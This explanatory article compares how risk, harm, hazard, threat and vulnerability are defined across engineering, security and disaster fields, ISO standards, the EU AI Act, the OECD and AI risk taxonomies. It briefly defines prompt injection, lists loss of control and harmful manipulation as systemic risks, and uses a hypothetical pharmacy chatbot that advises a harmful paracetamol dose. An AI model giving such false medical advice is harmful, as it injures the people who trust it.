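# Inconsistent use of risk, harm, hazard and threat across AI risk frameworks

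## What do risk, harm, hazard, threat and vulnerability mean?

AI risk frameworks are published lists, classifications and taxonomies of what can go wrong with artificial intelligence. Governments, standards bodies, companies and academics have produced dozens of them, and many label every entry a "risk", even though the entries are different kinds of things. Discrimination is something people suffer, and biased training data is one of its causes. Deceiving a user is something a system does. Openness to prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read, is a weakness. Anyone who counts these as four risks may be counting the same harm more than once, at different stages in how it comes about. Engineers, security specialists and disaster researchers faced this problem long before AI, and they use separate words for the stages, namely hazard, threat, vulnerability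 and harm. In most of these fields, risk is a judgement about how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. But the fields define the words differently, and a writer on AI can borrow from any of them.

### A robot that cannot see

In a hypothetical warehouse, robots carry crates along the same aisles that people walk. A loaded robot weighs 300 kilograms. A laser sensor on its front should stop it whenever somebody steps into its path, but one robot's sensor no longer detects dark clothing.

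That fault is a risk source, the broadest of the terms, which covers anything that can give rise to risk. Because of the fault, the robot drives at full speed down aisles where it cannot detect a person, which is the hazardous state. A hazard is a potential source of harm, so the robot in this state is both a hazard and a risk source, closer to the injury than the fault is. A worker in a navy jacket who walks into the aisle is exposed to the hazard. If the robot hits her, the collision is the event and her broken leg is the harm, a word that covers injury, damage or loss to people, organisations, society or the environment. The sequence from source through event to harm is a causal chain.

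Risk is an estimate about this whole chain rather than a step in it. It combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. Suppose that in a given year there is a 1-in-10 chance that the sensor fails without anybody noticing, a 1-in-5 chance that a worker in dark clothes then walks into the robot's path before a mechanic finds the fault, and a 1-in-4 chance that she cannot get out of the way. The risk is then a 1-in-200 chance per year (1/10 × 1/5 × 1/4) of a broken leg and twelve weeks off work. A fence between the robots and the workers would reduce the risk to almost nothing without fixing the sensor.

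Suppose the sensor has been repaired, but a man with a grudge against the company has worked out how to spoof it with a laser, so that it reports an empty aisle when somebody is standing there. He is a threat, which is a potential cause of an unwanted event, usually an adversary or something an adversary does. His attack works because the robot relies on a single sensor and doesn't check its readings against anything else. That is a vulnerability, a property of a system or a group that makes it susceptible to a hazard or a threat. As before, the robot fails to detect the worker, hits her and breaks her leg.

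One reason to have a separate word for an attacker, even when the injury is the same as in an accident, is intent. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2025) applies the vocabulary of safety engineering to AI and classes unintended harm as a safety accident or incident, and deliberate, malicious harm as a security event. Another reason is that the likelihood of an attack is estimated differently. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), from the US standards agency NIST, bases it on the adversary's intent, capability and choice of target. The guide also describes "threat shifting", in which adversaries respond to a new safeguard by waiting, picking a softer target, spending more or changing their method. An engineer can estimate a worn sensor's failure rate from past failures and expect the rate to hold after a safeguard is added, whereas an estimate for an attacker may go out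 of date as soon as a company acts on it.

### The same words in older fields

The definitions above are workable, but not everyone uses them. The engineer Stan Kaplan told a plenary session of the Society for Risk Analysis in 1996 that one of the society's first acts had been to set up a committee to define "risk". According to *The Words of Risk Analysis* (Kaplan, 1997), the committee gave up after four years, and its final report suggested that each author choose a definition and explain it clearly. Kaplan also proposed, half-seriously, that half the problems in the world come from people using the same words with different meanings, and the other half from people using different words with the same meaning. Both problems occur in the older fields.

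The plainest definitions come from machinery and product safety. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, is a manual for people who draft safety standards, published by the two main international standards bodies. It defines a hazard as a "potential source of harm", and harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. Risk combines how probable the harm is with how severe it would be, and the European Union's AI Act uses nearly the same definition. Guide 51 splits the probability into three parts: exposure to the hazard, the occurrence of a hazardous event, and the chance of avoiding or limiting the harm. The fractions in the warehouse calculation correspond to these parts, in a different order.

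Guide 51 also distinguishes a hazardous situation, in which people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard, from a hazardous event, which is an event that can cause harm. Earlier editions used the term "harmful event". The change makes sense because such an event may cause no harm, as when a robot drives blind down an aisle without hitting anyone.

Definitions of harm differ even within this field. Warren Forensics' *The Concepts of Hazard, Risk, and Harm in Machine Safeguarding* (2022) quotes ISO 12100, the general standard on machine design, which defines harm as "physical injury or damage to health". Damage to property, such as a crushed pallet, is therefore a harm under Guide 51 but not under ISO 12100. The range is much wider in AI. Habli observes that system safety traditionally began with physical damage to people, then expanded to property and, more recently, psychological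 health and the environment, while some writers on AI safety would add discrimination, misinformation, loss of privacy and threats to democratic institutions. He does not insist that all of these belong under "safety", but he wants assurance work to take them into account where they are causally relevant.

The word "hazard" is similarly loose. *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (Obi, Venkatesh and colleagues, 2026) takes from ISO 12100 a chain that runs from hazard to hazardous situation to harm, and applies it to robots that take orders from a language model. Its examples of hazards are a hot surface, a sharp edge and a heavy load. A hazardous situation begins when a person comes within the hazard's reach in space, time or cause. On that reading, the warehouse hazard is the robot's moving mass, present since delivery, and the sensor fault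 only explains why the robot fails to stop. But the definition of a hazard as a "potential source of harm" is broad. The British product-safety regulator OPSS, which adopts it in a lexicon for its own staff, notes that it covers products, substances, processes, premises, infrastructure and activities. One engineer could call the robot the hazard, another its motion and a third the fault, all citing the same definition.

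Translation can add to the confusion because the French *risque* means both risk and the potential source of harm, which is called a hazard in English, according to the entry *risk* (2013) in the IEC's international vocabulary.

System safety engineers define these terms more strictly. Nancy Leveson's method STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) starts with losses, which come at the end of the chain. A loss involves anything that stakeholders value and would find it unacceptable to lose, such as a life, a vehicle, a mission, a reputation or sensitive information. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* (2018) defines a hazard as a system state, or a set of conditions, that will lead to a loss in the worst-case surroundings. A chemical plant that releases toxic gas while the wind is blowing out to sea is therefore in a hazardous state, even if nobody breathes the gas.

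Under this definition a faulty sensor cannot be a hazard. Leveson and Thomas give "brake failure", "hydraulic leak" and "operator is distracted" as typical mistakes in lists of hazards, because these are causes of hazards. An entry for the warehouse would be something like "robot does not keep a safe distance from people", with a reference to the loss it leads to. Leveson and Thomas also exclude states that the system has to be in to do its job, such as "aircraft in flight", even though they could lead to a loss. The robot's moving mass, a hazard in the machinery sense, is excluded for the same reason, since the robot has to move to do its job.

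There are two practical reasons for being so strict. First, engineers can control whether a nuclear plant releases radioactive material, but they can't control the wind or, usually, where the nearest city is. The hazard is the last point at which the design can affect what happens. Second, a list that starts with broken parts will miss accidents in which nothing breaks. One of the handbook's cases is the Mars Polar Lander, which had sensitive sensors on its legs to detect touchdown. The sensors gave a false signal when the legs unfolded, which was expected behaviour, but the software requirements had left it out. The software treated the signal as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface. A warehouse could have a similar accident if a sensor worked perfectly but the software responded to it only in marked crossing zones.

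Information security uses different terms. NIST describes a sequence in which a threat source initiates a threat event, the event exploits a vulnerability, and the result is an adverse impact, which NIST equates with harm. The sequence does not include hazard. Risk is a function of the impact and its likelihood, which is close to the definition in product safety. In information security, however, the impact may fall on an organisation's mission, image or reputation as well as on individuals or the nation.

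NIST counts something as a threat if it could do damage through an information system, by unauthorised access, loss or alteration of information, or denial of service. This definition includes more than hostile acts, although most people take the word to imply an enemy. NIST lists hostile attacks first among its threat sources. The others are human errors, failures of equipment or software, and disasters or accidents beyond the organisation's control. In NIST's example, a server going offline is the same threat event whether the cause is a flood of hostile traffic, a malicious administrator, an honest administrative mistake, a hardware fault or a power cut. The worn sensor and the man with the laser are therefore both threat sources. A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat source could exploit, and NIST looks for such weaknesses in procedures, governance and supply chains as well as in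 machines.

Disaster researchers instead use "vulnerability" for a characteristic of the people or things exposed to a hazard. Climate-ADAPT, the European Union's site on adapting to climate change, illustrates the difference between hazard, exposure and vulnerability with drought. The hazard is how often droughts occur and how intense they are, the exposure is the farmland, and the vulnerability is how well the crops withstand drought and whether the fields have irrigation. In the warehouse, the exposure is the number of people in the aisles, and a vulnerable worker might be one with poor hearing who does not notice the robot's motor. A security specialist looking for the vulnerability would examine the robot, while a disaster researcher would consider the worker. Guide 51 uses the word much as disaster researchers do, defining a "vulnerable consumer" as one at greater risk because of age,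 literacy, physical or mental condition, or lack of access to safety information. An AI framework that lists "vulnerabilities" could therefore mean either software flaws or traits of users, such as loneliness in teenagers, and there is good authority for both meanings.

*Hazard*, an entry in the terminology of the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR), defines a hazard as any process, phenomenon or human activity that may cause loss of life, injury, damage, disruption or environmental degradation. The definition excludes armed conflict, which has its own body of law. A separate UNDRR entry, *Hazardous event* (2017), covers the occurrence of a hazard in a particular place at a particular time. For example, if flooding is a hazard on a certain river, each flood there is a hazardous event.

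Climate science can define risk without reference to probability. In *The Concept of Risk in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report*, Reisinger, Howden and Vera (2020) give its core definition as "the potential for adverse consequences". They wrote this guidance for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, because the IPCC's use of the concept, as it concedes, "has not been fully consistent" between its working groups or from one assessment to the next. Definitions differ more among other bodies, as shown by the official definitions of hazard collected by the German research organisation Fraunhofer. The Council of Europe defines hazard as a dangerous event or circumstance that may or may not lead to an emergency. The European Union's Joint Research Centre defines it as "the absence or lack of predictability", which most other fields would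 call uncertainty.

The definition of risk that differs most comes from organisational risk management, the discipline of company boards and risk registers. Its main standard is ISO 31000, and its dictionary is ISO 31073, which India has adopted word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022). The dictionary defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", and *Glossary* (Kovalevsky, 2023) lists the same definition for ISO 31000. An effect is any deviation from what the organisation expected, and it can be positive. If the company hopes to ship 10,000 orders a day, its risk includes both the chance that the robots will let it ship 12,000 and the chance that an accident will close the building for a week. One approved way to treat a risk is therefore to take more of it in pursuit of an opportunity, which would be out of place in a manual on machine guards.

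ISO 31073 covers the risks that organisations face and defines a consequence as an outcome that affects objectives. The injury to the worker's leg therefore counts through its effect on the organisation's objectives. These can include health and safety, and a note adds that objectives relate to the needs and expectations of interested parties. How much the injury matters still depends on what the organisation has set out to achieve.

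ISO 31073 also illustrates the problem in Kaplan's second theorem, the use of different words with the same meaning. It defines a hazard as a "source of potential harm" and a threat as a potential source of "danger, harm, or other undesirable outcome", so the two terms overlap almost entirely. A threat in this sense need not involve an adversary or a computer. A vulnerability is an intrinsic property that makes something susceptible to a risk source, a definition broad enough to cover both the sensor and the worker.

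The standards bodies knew that safety specialists and managers used these terms differently. An earlier risk vocabulary, ISO/IEC's *Risk management vocabulary guidelines for use in standards* (2002), referred readers to Guide 51 for safety matters. The two vocabularies have coexisted ever since, each with the authority of an international standard, so "risk as defined by ISO" could refer to either definition.

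### Risk as a list of scenarios

A more mathematical answer came from nuclear engineering. For Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, anyone who asks about a risk is asking what can happen, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be if it did. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario s, its probability p and its consequence x. The risk is the set of all of them:

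R = {(sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ)}, i = 1, 2, …, N

For the warehouse, again with invented numbers and with damage in weeks of lost work, a short list of scenarios in order of rising damage might be:

| Scenario | Probability per year | Weeks lost | Probability of losing at least this much |
|---|---|---|---|
| A worker trips over a parked robot | 0.06 | 1 | 0.0651 |
| A robot with a faulty sensor breaks a worker's leg | 0.005 | 12 | 0.0051 |
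| A robot knocks a loaded rack onto a worker | 0.0001 | 500 | 0.0001 |

The last column is the running total of the probabilities, starting from the bottom row. Plotting this total against the weeks lost gives what Kaplan and Garrick call the risk curve.

Many engineers would reduce all this to a single number by multiplying probability by damage. TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, a page from an online engineering textbook, shows this method, which gives an expected loss in units such as euros per year. Kaplan and Garrick find it misleading, as the table shows. The trip and the broken leg each come to 0.06 weeks per year, so the formula gives a frequent nuisance the same value as a rare, serious injury. The total for all three scenarios, 0.17 weeks per year, does not show the possibility of ten years' lost work in the bottom row. For Kaplan and Garrick, risk is the curve itself, not its average.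 Their approach is still in use, and Paté-Cornell's *Quantitative Risk Analysis* cites it for the practice of computing both the probability and the consequences of each failure scenario. The paper also allows risk to mean only the probability that a system fails within a given time, which leaves out the consequences.

Kaplan and Garrick also distinguish risk from hazard. In their example, the ocean is a hazard to everybody, but crossing it in a rowboat carries a great risk and crossing it in the liner *Queen Elizabeth* a small one. They write this as "risk = hazard / safeguards", so more safeguards can make a risk as small as one likes but never zero. In terms of the triplets, a hazard is a risk without the probabilities, a set of pairs (sᵢ, xᵢ) of scenarios and their consequences. By this definition, a list of what could happen and how bad it would be, with no estimate of likelihood, is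 a list of hazards, whatever its title.

Knowing about a hazard is one of the safeguards against it, so a driver who knows about a hole in the road around the corner runs less risk than one who does not. Kaplan and Garrick go further and treat risk as relative to the observer. They recall a man in Los Angeles who did not know that somebody had put a rattlesnake in his mailbox. He would have said that reaching in for his mail was no risk, but anyone who knew about the snake would have disagreed. The warehouse worker is similarly unaware of the danger until a mechanic tests the sensor.

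Critics of a large reactor safety study had objected that no list of scenarios is ever complete, and that the dangerous scenarios are those nobody has thought of. Kaplan and Garrick accepted this and added a category for everything not otherwise on the list. Analysts would estimate its probability from the evidence, as they would for any other category. The extra category has some value because it requires analysts to quantify their ignorance, though the estimate will be rough where experience is limited. Kaplan and Garrick also said in a footnote that the categories should be mutually exclusive, so that no event appears in more than one. Listing "faulty sensor", "collision" and "broken leg" as three separate rows would break this condition, because all three belong to one scenario.

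### Roles in a chain

The warehouse accident takes the following labels in each field.

| Field | The faulty sensor | The robot driving blind towards a worker | The broken leg | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machinery and product safety | Cause of a hazardous event; on a wide reading, a hazard | Hazardous situation | Harm | Probability and severity of the harm |
| System safety (STPA) | Cause of a hazard | Hazard | Loss | No figure needed to list the hazards |
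| Information security | Threat source | Threat event | Adverse impact | Function of likelihood and impact |
| Disaster research | Origin of a human-induced hazard | Hazardous event, with a person exposed | Adverse consequence | Result of hazard, exposure and vulnerability |
| Organisational risk management | Risk source | Event, which can also be a risk source | Consequence | Effect of uncertainty on objectives, good or bad |
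| Kaplan and Garrick | Start of a scenario | Middle of the same scenario | Consequence | The full set of triplets |

The labels differ, but every row follows the same column order. Something gives rise to trouble, something happens, and somebody is worse off. An entry's stage is its place in this order: source, event or harm. Hazard, threat, vulnerability and harm describe the role something plays in a particular causal chain, so the same thing can have different roles in different chains, just as one person can be a tenant in one lease and a landlord in another.

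A chain is a simplification. Leveson and Thomas object that traditional hazard analysis, which traces accidents back through a line of failures, fails when parts of a system feed back on one another. In their model, a chain of events is only a special case. This is a strong objection to trying to find every cause of an accident by working backwards from the injury, but a weaker one to using stages to sort entries, because their own method depends on distinguishing causes, hazards and losses, and they repeatedly warn analysts against confusing them. The safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf has criticised AI developers for much the same confusion.

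The end of one chain can also be the beginning of the next. According to two notes in ISO 31073 (Bureau of Indian Standards edition), an event can itself be a risk source, and any consequence can escalate through "cascading and cumulative effects". The IPCC likewise describes climate risks that cascade, with one event triggering another.

A data breach at a hospital can be a harm to one patient and a hazard to another. If a patient's employer can now read her diagnosis, the exposure of her records is itself a harm. Another patient notices nothing until three months later, when a fraudster uses his leaked date of birth and address to borrow money in his name. For him, the breach was a hazard, the fraud was the event, and the debt is the harm. The older fields also classify the breach differently. Leveson and Thomas list the leak of sensitive information as an example of a loss. NIST places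 unauthorised disclosure earlier in the chain and measures its impact by the harm that follows. Under Guide 51, the leak alone is not yet a harm because it has damaged nobody's health or property, but the stolen money is. The entry "data breach" therefore can't be assigned to a stage unless the list specifies who suffers and where the chain ends.

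## How do AI laws, standards and official reports define these words?

Governments and standards bodies took most of their AI definitions from the older fields, but not all from the same one. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024 with duties that start in stages, follows product safety. The main international standard on AI risk follows organisational risk management. The OECD, an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, uses "hazard" in a sense closer to what disaster researchers call a hazardous event.

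A hypothetical program that ranks job applications for employers illustrates the differences. A software company trained it on ten years of past hiring decisions, and in testing it ranks qualified women below equally qualified men. No employer has used it yet. The skewed training data are the risk source, and the biased ranking is the hazard. The first use on real applicants would be the event, and the harm would be a qualified woman not getting an interview.

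### Risk and harm in the AI Act

The official text of the EU AI Act, on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, defines risk as a combination of how likely harm is to occur and how severe it would be. An amending regulation, known as the Digital Omnibus and in force since 27 July 2026, left this definition unchanged. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment changes Article 3 only by redefining "safety component" and adding two definitions about company size.

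Article 3 of the AI Act has dozens of definitions but none for harm, hazard, threat or vulnerability. The European Commission's webinar slides, *Risk management logic of the AI Act and related standards* (2024), define harm as "injury or damage", use Guide 51's definition of hazard, and describe both definitions as standard in EU product law. The slide with these definitions also matches the Act's definition of risk to Guide 51's and contrasts it with definitions based on the effect of uncertainty.

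"Injury or damage" fits a warehouse robot more easily than the hiring tool, because a woman who drops from fourth to fortieth place in a ranking has no injury and has lost no property. The Act does protect her, since its rules for high-risk systems cover risks to fundamental rights as well as to health and safety. But the drafters seem to have been unsure whether to call what happens to her a harm. Their definition of a "serious incident" covers serious harm to health, property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure, while for rights it uses the phrase "the infringement of obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights". A breach of law has no obvious severity to combine with a probability, so somebody has to decide how bad a lost interview is before the Act's formula for risk can apply to it.

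The Commission sorts AI systems into four tiers, mainly by what they are for. The tiers run from prohibited practices such as social scoring down to systems with minimal or no risk, and recruitment is in the "high-risk" tier. A hiring tool that treated men and women identically would still be "high-risk", although its risk in the sense of Article 3(2) might be small.

The Act also defines "systemic risk", which applies to general-purpose models such as those behind chatbots. The risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of these models and able to spread at scale along the value chain. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

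This definition does not fit well with the one for plain "risk". A faulty model and the harm it does can spread along a value chain, but a combination of probability and severity can't. An "actual" negative effect has already happened, so nobody needs to estimate its probability. The accompanying explanation on the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 110* page similarly gives both events, such as major accidents, and harms, such as serious consequences for public health, as examples of systemic risks. It does separate some sources of risk from the risks themselves, listing misuse, a model's reliability and its access to tools as conditions that influence the risks.

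The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the Commission has endorsed the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice as a tool developers can use to comply with the Act. The code's safety chapter, from July 2025, lists four systemic risks for the most capable models: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. It treats a model's capabilities and propensities as sources of these risks, which separates source from risk more clearly than the Act does. But the four risks belong to different stages on the way to harm. Loss of control, for example, is an event, and whether it harms anyone depends on what the model does next.

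### The organisation's objectives or the applicant's rights

CEN-CENELEC's *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), the European edition of the international standard ISO/IEC 23894, offers guidance on AI risk to organisations that develop, produce, deploy or use AI. The standard builds on ISO 31000, so it counts both good and bad effects on an organisation's objectives as risk.

Suppose 2,000 qualified women apply to one employer in a year, and the hiring tool would push 150 of them below the cut-off for an interview. The tool would also save €400,000 of recruiters' time, and the employer expects discrimination claims to cost €50,000. (These figures are invented.) If the employer's only objective is to save money, the tool looks like an opportunity worth €350,000. Under the AI Act, the risk depends on how likely the women are to lose their interviews and how serious that would be for them, and the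 saving is not part of it.

*Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 policy brief by Josep Soler Garrido and colleagues at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, criticises the ISO approach on this ground. It says that international standards "tend to focus on protecting the objectives of organisations using AI", whereas standards for the Act should focus on risks to individuals, and it calls the differences between the two "fundamental". The brief gives its authors' own views, but the Commission's FAQ similarly says that the "goals and definitions" of ISO/IEC 42001, a related standard on AI management systems, do not align with what the Act requires.

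In ISO's defence, an organisation can have any objectives it likes, including equal treatment. iTeh Standards' *EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024) notes that the annexes to ISO/IEC 23894 describe common AI objectives and risk sources. An employer that adopts fairness as an objective has to take the 150 women into account, and even a purely selfish employer has some reason to worry about a tool that hides good candidates. But the criticism still holds, because the women's protection depends on which objectives the employer chooses and how much weight it gives them, and a law on fundamental rights can't leave that choice to the employer.

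Even if ISO adopted the Act's definition of risk, ISO/IEC 23894 would still be unsuitable as a standard for the Act. Under EU law, a company that follows an officially recognised European standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity", meaning that authorities presume it has met the legal requirements the standard covers. Soler Garrido and colleagues point out that a document containing only guidance, such as ISO/IEC 23894, cannot have this effect. They also want standards that examine the product more than the organisation using it. However, the JRC's earlier *Analysis of the preliminary AI standardisation work plan* found that international standards already covered part of the Act's requirements.

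In 2024 the European standards committee for AI declined to develop the risk management standard jointly with ISO and IEC because of the "specificities of the European context", according to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2024), a trade union publication. The draft that followed in May 2026, prEN 18228, starts from product safety. It treats risk as the Act does and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations" (iTeh Standards, *AI Risk Management*). Providers, the companies that put AI systems on the market, have to identify hazards, estimate and control the risks, and check that the controls work. One annex explains how a hazard relates to a risk scenario, a hazardous situation and a harm, and another discusses when an interference with fundamental rights might be acceptable.

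Unlike Guide 51, the draft covers damage to property, the environment or critical infrastructure only when the damage can affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The warehouse's crushed pallet is a harm under Guide 51 but would probably not count under the draft unless somebody was standing near it. The wording may still change before publication, which iTeh Standards lists as March 2027. The German standards body DIN (2026) collected public comments until 11 November 2026.

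NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) falls between the two positions. Its definition of risk, adapted from ISO 31000, allows for positive consequences but measures risk by the probability of an event and the size of its consequences. *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) summarises the framework's method as assessing likelihood and impact. The framework includes harm to people, organisations and wider ecosystems. The women's lost interviews and the employer's legal bill would both count as harm, and an analyst would have to distinguish them.

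The *Risks and harms* page from Australia's industry department separates harms to people, groups and societal structures from an organisation's commercial, reputational and regulatory risks. Its examples of harm to people include job opportunities lost through a biased recruitment tool. This arrangement seems sensible because a company sees how its mistake would harm others before it sees the risks to itself. AIRO, a machine-readable vocabulary for AI risk, is a more formal attempt to reconcile ISO's terms with the Act's.

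### When a hazard is an event

In 2024, the OECD defined an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. The harm may be to people's health, to critical infrastructure, to human rights and certain other legal rights, or to property, communities or the environment. The OECD defined an AI hazard as an event, circumstance or series of events that could plausibly lead to an AI incident.

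An OECD hazard is an event or a situation, while a Guide 51 hazard is the potential source of harm. The OECD's word "circumstance" narrows the difference, and the unused hiring tool is a hazard under both definitions. But for a product-safety engineer using Guide 51, the hazard is the biased ranking, while for the OECD it is the situation in which a company has developed a tool that could plausibly lead to discrimination.

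Once somebody uses the tool, the two definitions of hazard apply to different things. Suppose an employer tries it for a week, and on Friday a recruiter notices that the top twenty candidates are all men. She ranks the applications again by hand, and nobody loses an interview. The OECD would class the week's trial as a hazard, because it could plausibly have led to harm. Under Guide 51, the hazard is still the biased ranking, and the trial was a hazardous situation that did not result in harm.

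If the recruiter had not noticed the problem, a qualified woman would have missed her interview, and the OECD would class the episode as an incident instead of a hazard. Under Guide 51, the biased ranking is a hazard whether or not she misses the interview, and it remains one until somebody fixes the tool. If the company sold the same tool to fifty employers, a safety engineer might record one hazard while an OECD analyst recorded fifty.

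The OECD's definition also differs from Guide 51's in using the word "plausibly", which sets a rough threshold of likelihood. Guide 51 leaves likelihood out of its definition of a hazard and includes it in the later assessment of risk. Anyone using the OECD's definition to compile a list of AI hazards has to judge how probable each one is before including it, usually without a numerical estimate.

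The OECD had practical reasons to define a hazard this way. It runs a public monitor of AI incidents and hazards, and each entry needs a date and a place. A latent flaw in a program has neither until somebody finds it or it causes trouble. The International AI Safety Report, which an international panel of experts writes with the backing of about thirty countries, also defined a hazard in its first edition of January 2025 as an event or activity with the potential to cause harm. Both definitions are closer to the UN disaster office's "hazardous event" than to a product-safety hazard.

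The AI Act has no equivalent of the OECD's "hazard". An event is a "serious incident" under the Act only if it has already led to one of the listed outcomes, which are much the same as the OECD's. Of the two, only the OECD's terms cover the week-long trial that ended well.

### Sorting by source and sorting by harm

Official texts also differ in how they group what they list. The second edition of the International AI Safety Report, from February 2026, uses three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. The first two are based on the cause, either a person's intent or a system's failure, while the third covers effects that spread across society, such as those on jobs and human autonomy. In the AI Act, by contrast, a systemic risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. Large numbers of less capable chatbots could therefore pose a systemic risk in the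 report's sense but not in the Act's.

China's AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, official guidance from September 2025, also sorts risks mainly by origin. It separates risks inherent in the technology, risks that arise when people apply it, and secondary risks that follow from its application. The hiring tool could go in the first group, which includes bias as a flaw of models and algorithms, or in the third, which includes wider effects such as the worsening of social prejudice that this bias causes.

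The Australian page sorts by who is harmed, and a separate table lists technical features that make harm more likely, such as biased data or a high level of automation. Sorting by source is useful to a developer, who needs to know where a problem comes from to fix it. An equality regulator would start from the people affected, and would want skewed data, badly worded job advertisements and prejudiced interviewers under the same heading, because all three keep women from getting jobs.

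*The terminology of AI regulation*, by Coleman, Baldridge and Sandhu at the University of Toronto, describes the EU's AI Act as based on risk and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which lapsed in 2025, as based on harm. The difference is smaller than these labels suggest, because the EU defines risk in terms of harm. The paper explains that risk implies something that "has not yet occurred, but might". Yet its "clear example of AI risk in action" is an Amazon recruiting tool that had already favoured men over women in practice, which by the paper's own definition is more than a risk.

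### What the hiring tool's maker would have to do

Of these texts, only the AI Act imposes legal duties on the company. The Act classes recruitment as a high-risk use, and Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to run a risk management system throughout the product's life. The company would have to identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, then estimate and evaluate them. It would have to include the bias, which it knows about from its own tests.

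Article 9 also sets an order for the remedies, as the Commission's slides explain. The company must first eliminate or reduce the risk through design as far as technically feasible, perhaps by retraining the tool on better data. For any risk it can't eliminate, it must add controls where appropriate, such as a human check of every shortlist. It must also give employers the required information and, where appropriate, training. A warning in the manual that the tool may disadvantage women would not be enough if the company could have fixed the ranking.

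The company would have to test the tool before putting it on the market, against metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" set in advance. It might decide, for example, that shortlisting rates for equally qualified men and women must differ by no more than two percentage points. Passing such a test would not show how likely the harm is in practice, because one employer may read every application while another reads only the top ten. Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé (2026), in *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?*, note that behaviour in controlled evaluations does not always predict how a system performs in use. They distinguish risk from uncertainty, which arises when nobody can reliably estimate the likelihood, the severity or both. Because the tool has not yet been used, at least some of what the company records as risk will be uncertainty in their sense.

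None of these duties applies yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus moved the date to 2 December 2027 for a group of uses that includes employment, as the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. According to the recitals in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), late standards were one of the reasons compliance was harder than expected. If the company puts the tool on the market before 2 December 2027, the high-risk rules will apply only if it later makes significant changes to the design, although tools intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A biased tool that goes on sale in November 2027 and is never significantly redesigned could therefore stay outside Article 9. Employers who used it would still have to obey existing discrimination law, which the AI Act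 leaves in place.

The Omnibus already allows providers to process sensitive personal data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, subject to safeguards. A company would need this permission to find out whether its tool also ranks disabled applicants or ethnic minorities lower, but not to compare men with women, because sex is not on the EU's list of specially protected data.

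The other texts are voluntary or purely descriptive. The table gives the closest label in each text for the tool, which is biased but has not been used.

| Text | Nearest label for the unused tool | What follows before anyone uses it |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-risk system posing a risk to fundamental rights | From December 2027: assess, reduce and test; no incident to report |
| General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | None, since the tool is not a general-purpose model | Nothing for the tool's maker |
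| prEN 18228 (draft) | Hazard, with no harm yet | Once final and officially recognised, a way to show compliance with the Act |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | Risk source; a risk if it could affect objectives | Guidance to assess, treat and record it |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | Risk, judged by likelihood and impact | Voluntary assessment and controls |
| OECD definitions | AI hazard | No duty; a possible entry in the public monitor |
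| International AI Safety Report | Malfunction | None |
| China's Framework 2.0 | Risk inherent in the technology | Recommended countermeasures |

No text in the table would require the company to tell outsiders about the bias before the tool is used. The OECD has a term for this situation, but its monitor draws on news reports, so a flaw known only to the company's testers would be unlikely to appear there. Once the high-risk rules apply, the company would first have to report to the authorities after an employer had used the tool and it had led to a breach of anti-discrimination law, which would count as a serious incident. The company would need to learn of the breach before it could report it, and a woman who was not offered an interview may not know that a program ranked her.

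## What do AI risk frameworks list when they say they list risks?

Companies, academics and security groups publish lists of AI risks that often use terms less precisely than the laws and standards do, and a list's title doesn't reliably describe its entries. For example, lists of "harms" contain causes of harm, and one prominent list of "hazards" includes violent crime.

A hypothetical case helps sort the entries. A pharmacy's chatbot tells a customer that he can safely take 8 grams of paracetamol a day, twice the usual adult limit. He believes it and takes that much, and four days later he is in hospital with liver damage. The source is a language model that produces fluent text whether or not it is true. His trust in the chatbot is a vulnerability because it leaves him open to a wrong answer. The wrong answer and the overdose are events, and the liver damage is the harm.

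### Lists of risks

In 2022 Laura Weidinger and colleagues, most of them at DeepMind, published *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models*, which several later lists have drawn on. It sorts 21 risks under six headings: malicious uses; information hazards; discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; environmental and socioeconomic harms; misinformation harms; and human-computer interaction harms. The word "risks" in the title covers all 21, but three of the headings contain "harms", one contains "hazards" and one contains "uses". In a 2023 follow-up, the DeepMind team replaced "information hazards" with "information and safety harms".

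The entries under the headings are just as mixed. Greater inequality is a harm, a leak of private data is an event, and a model's ability to make disinformation cheaper is a source. Two entries under "misinformation harms" would each cover a different stage of the pharmacy customer's accident. One is the spread of false information, and the other is the material harm that false information does in fields such as medicine.

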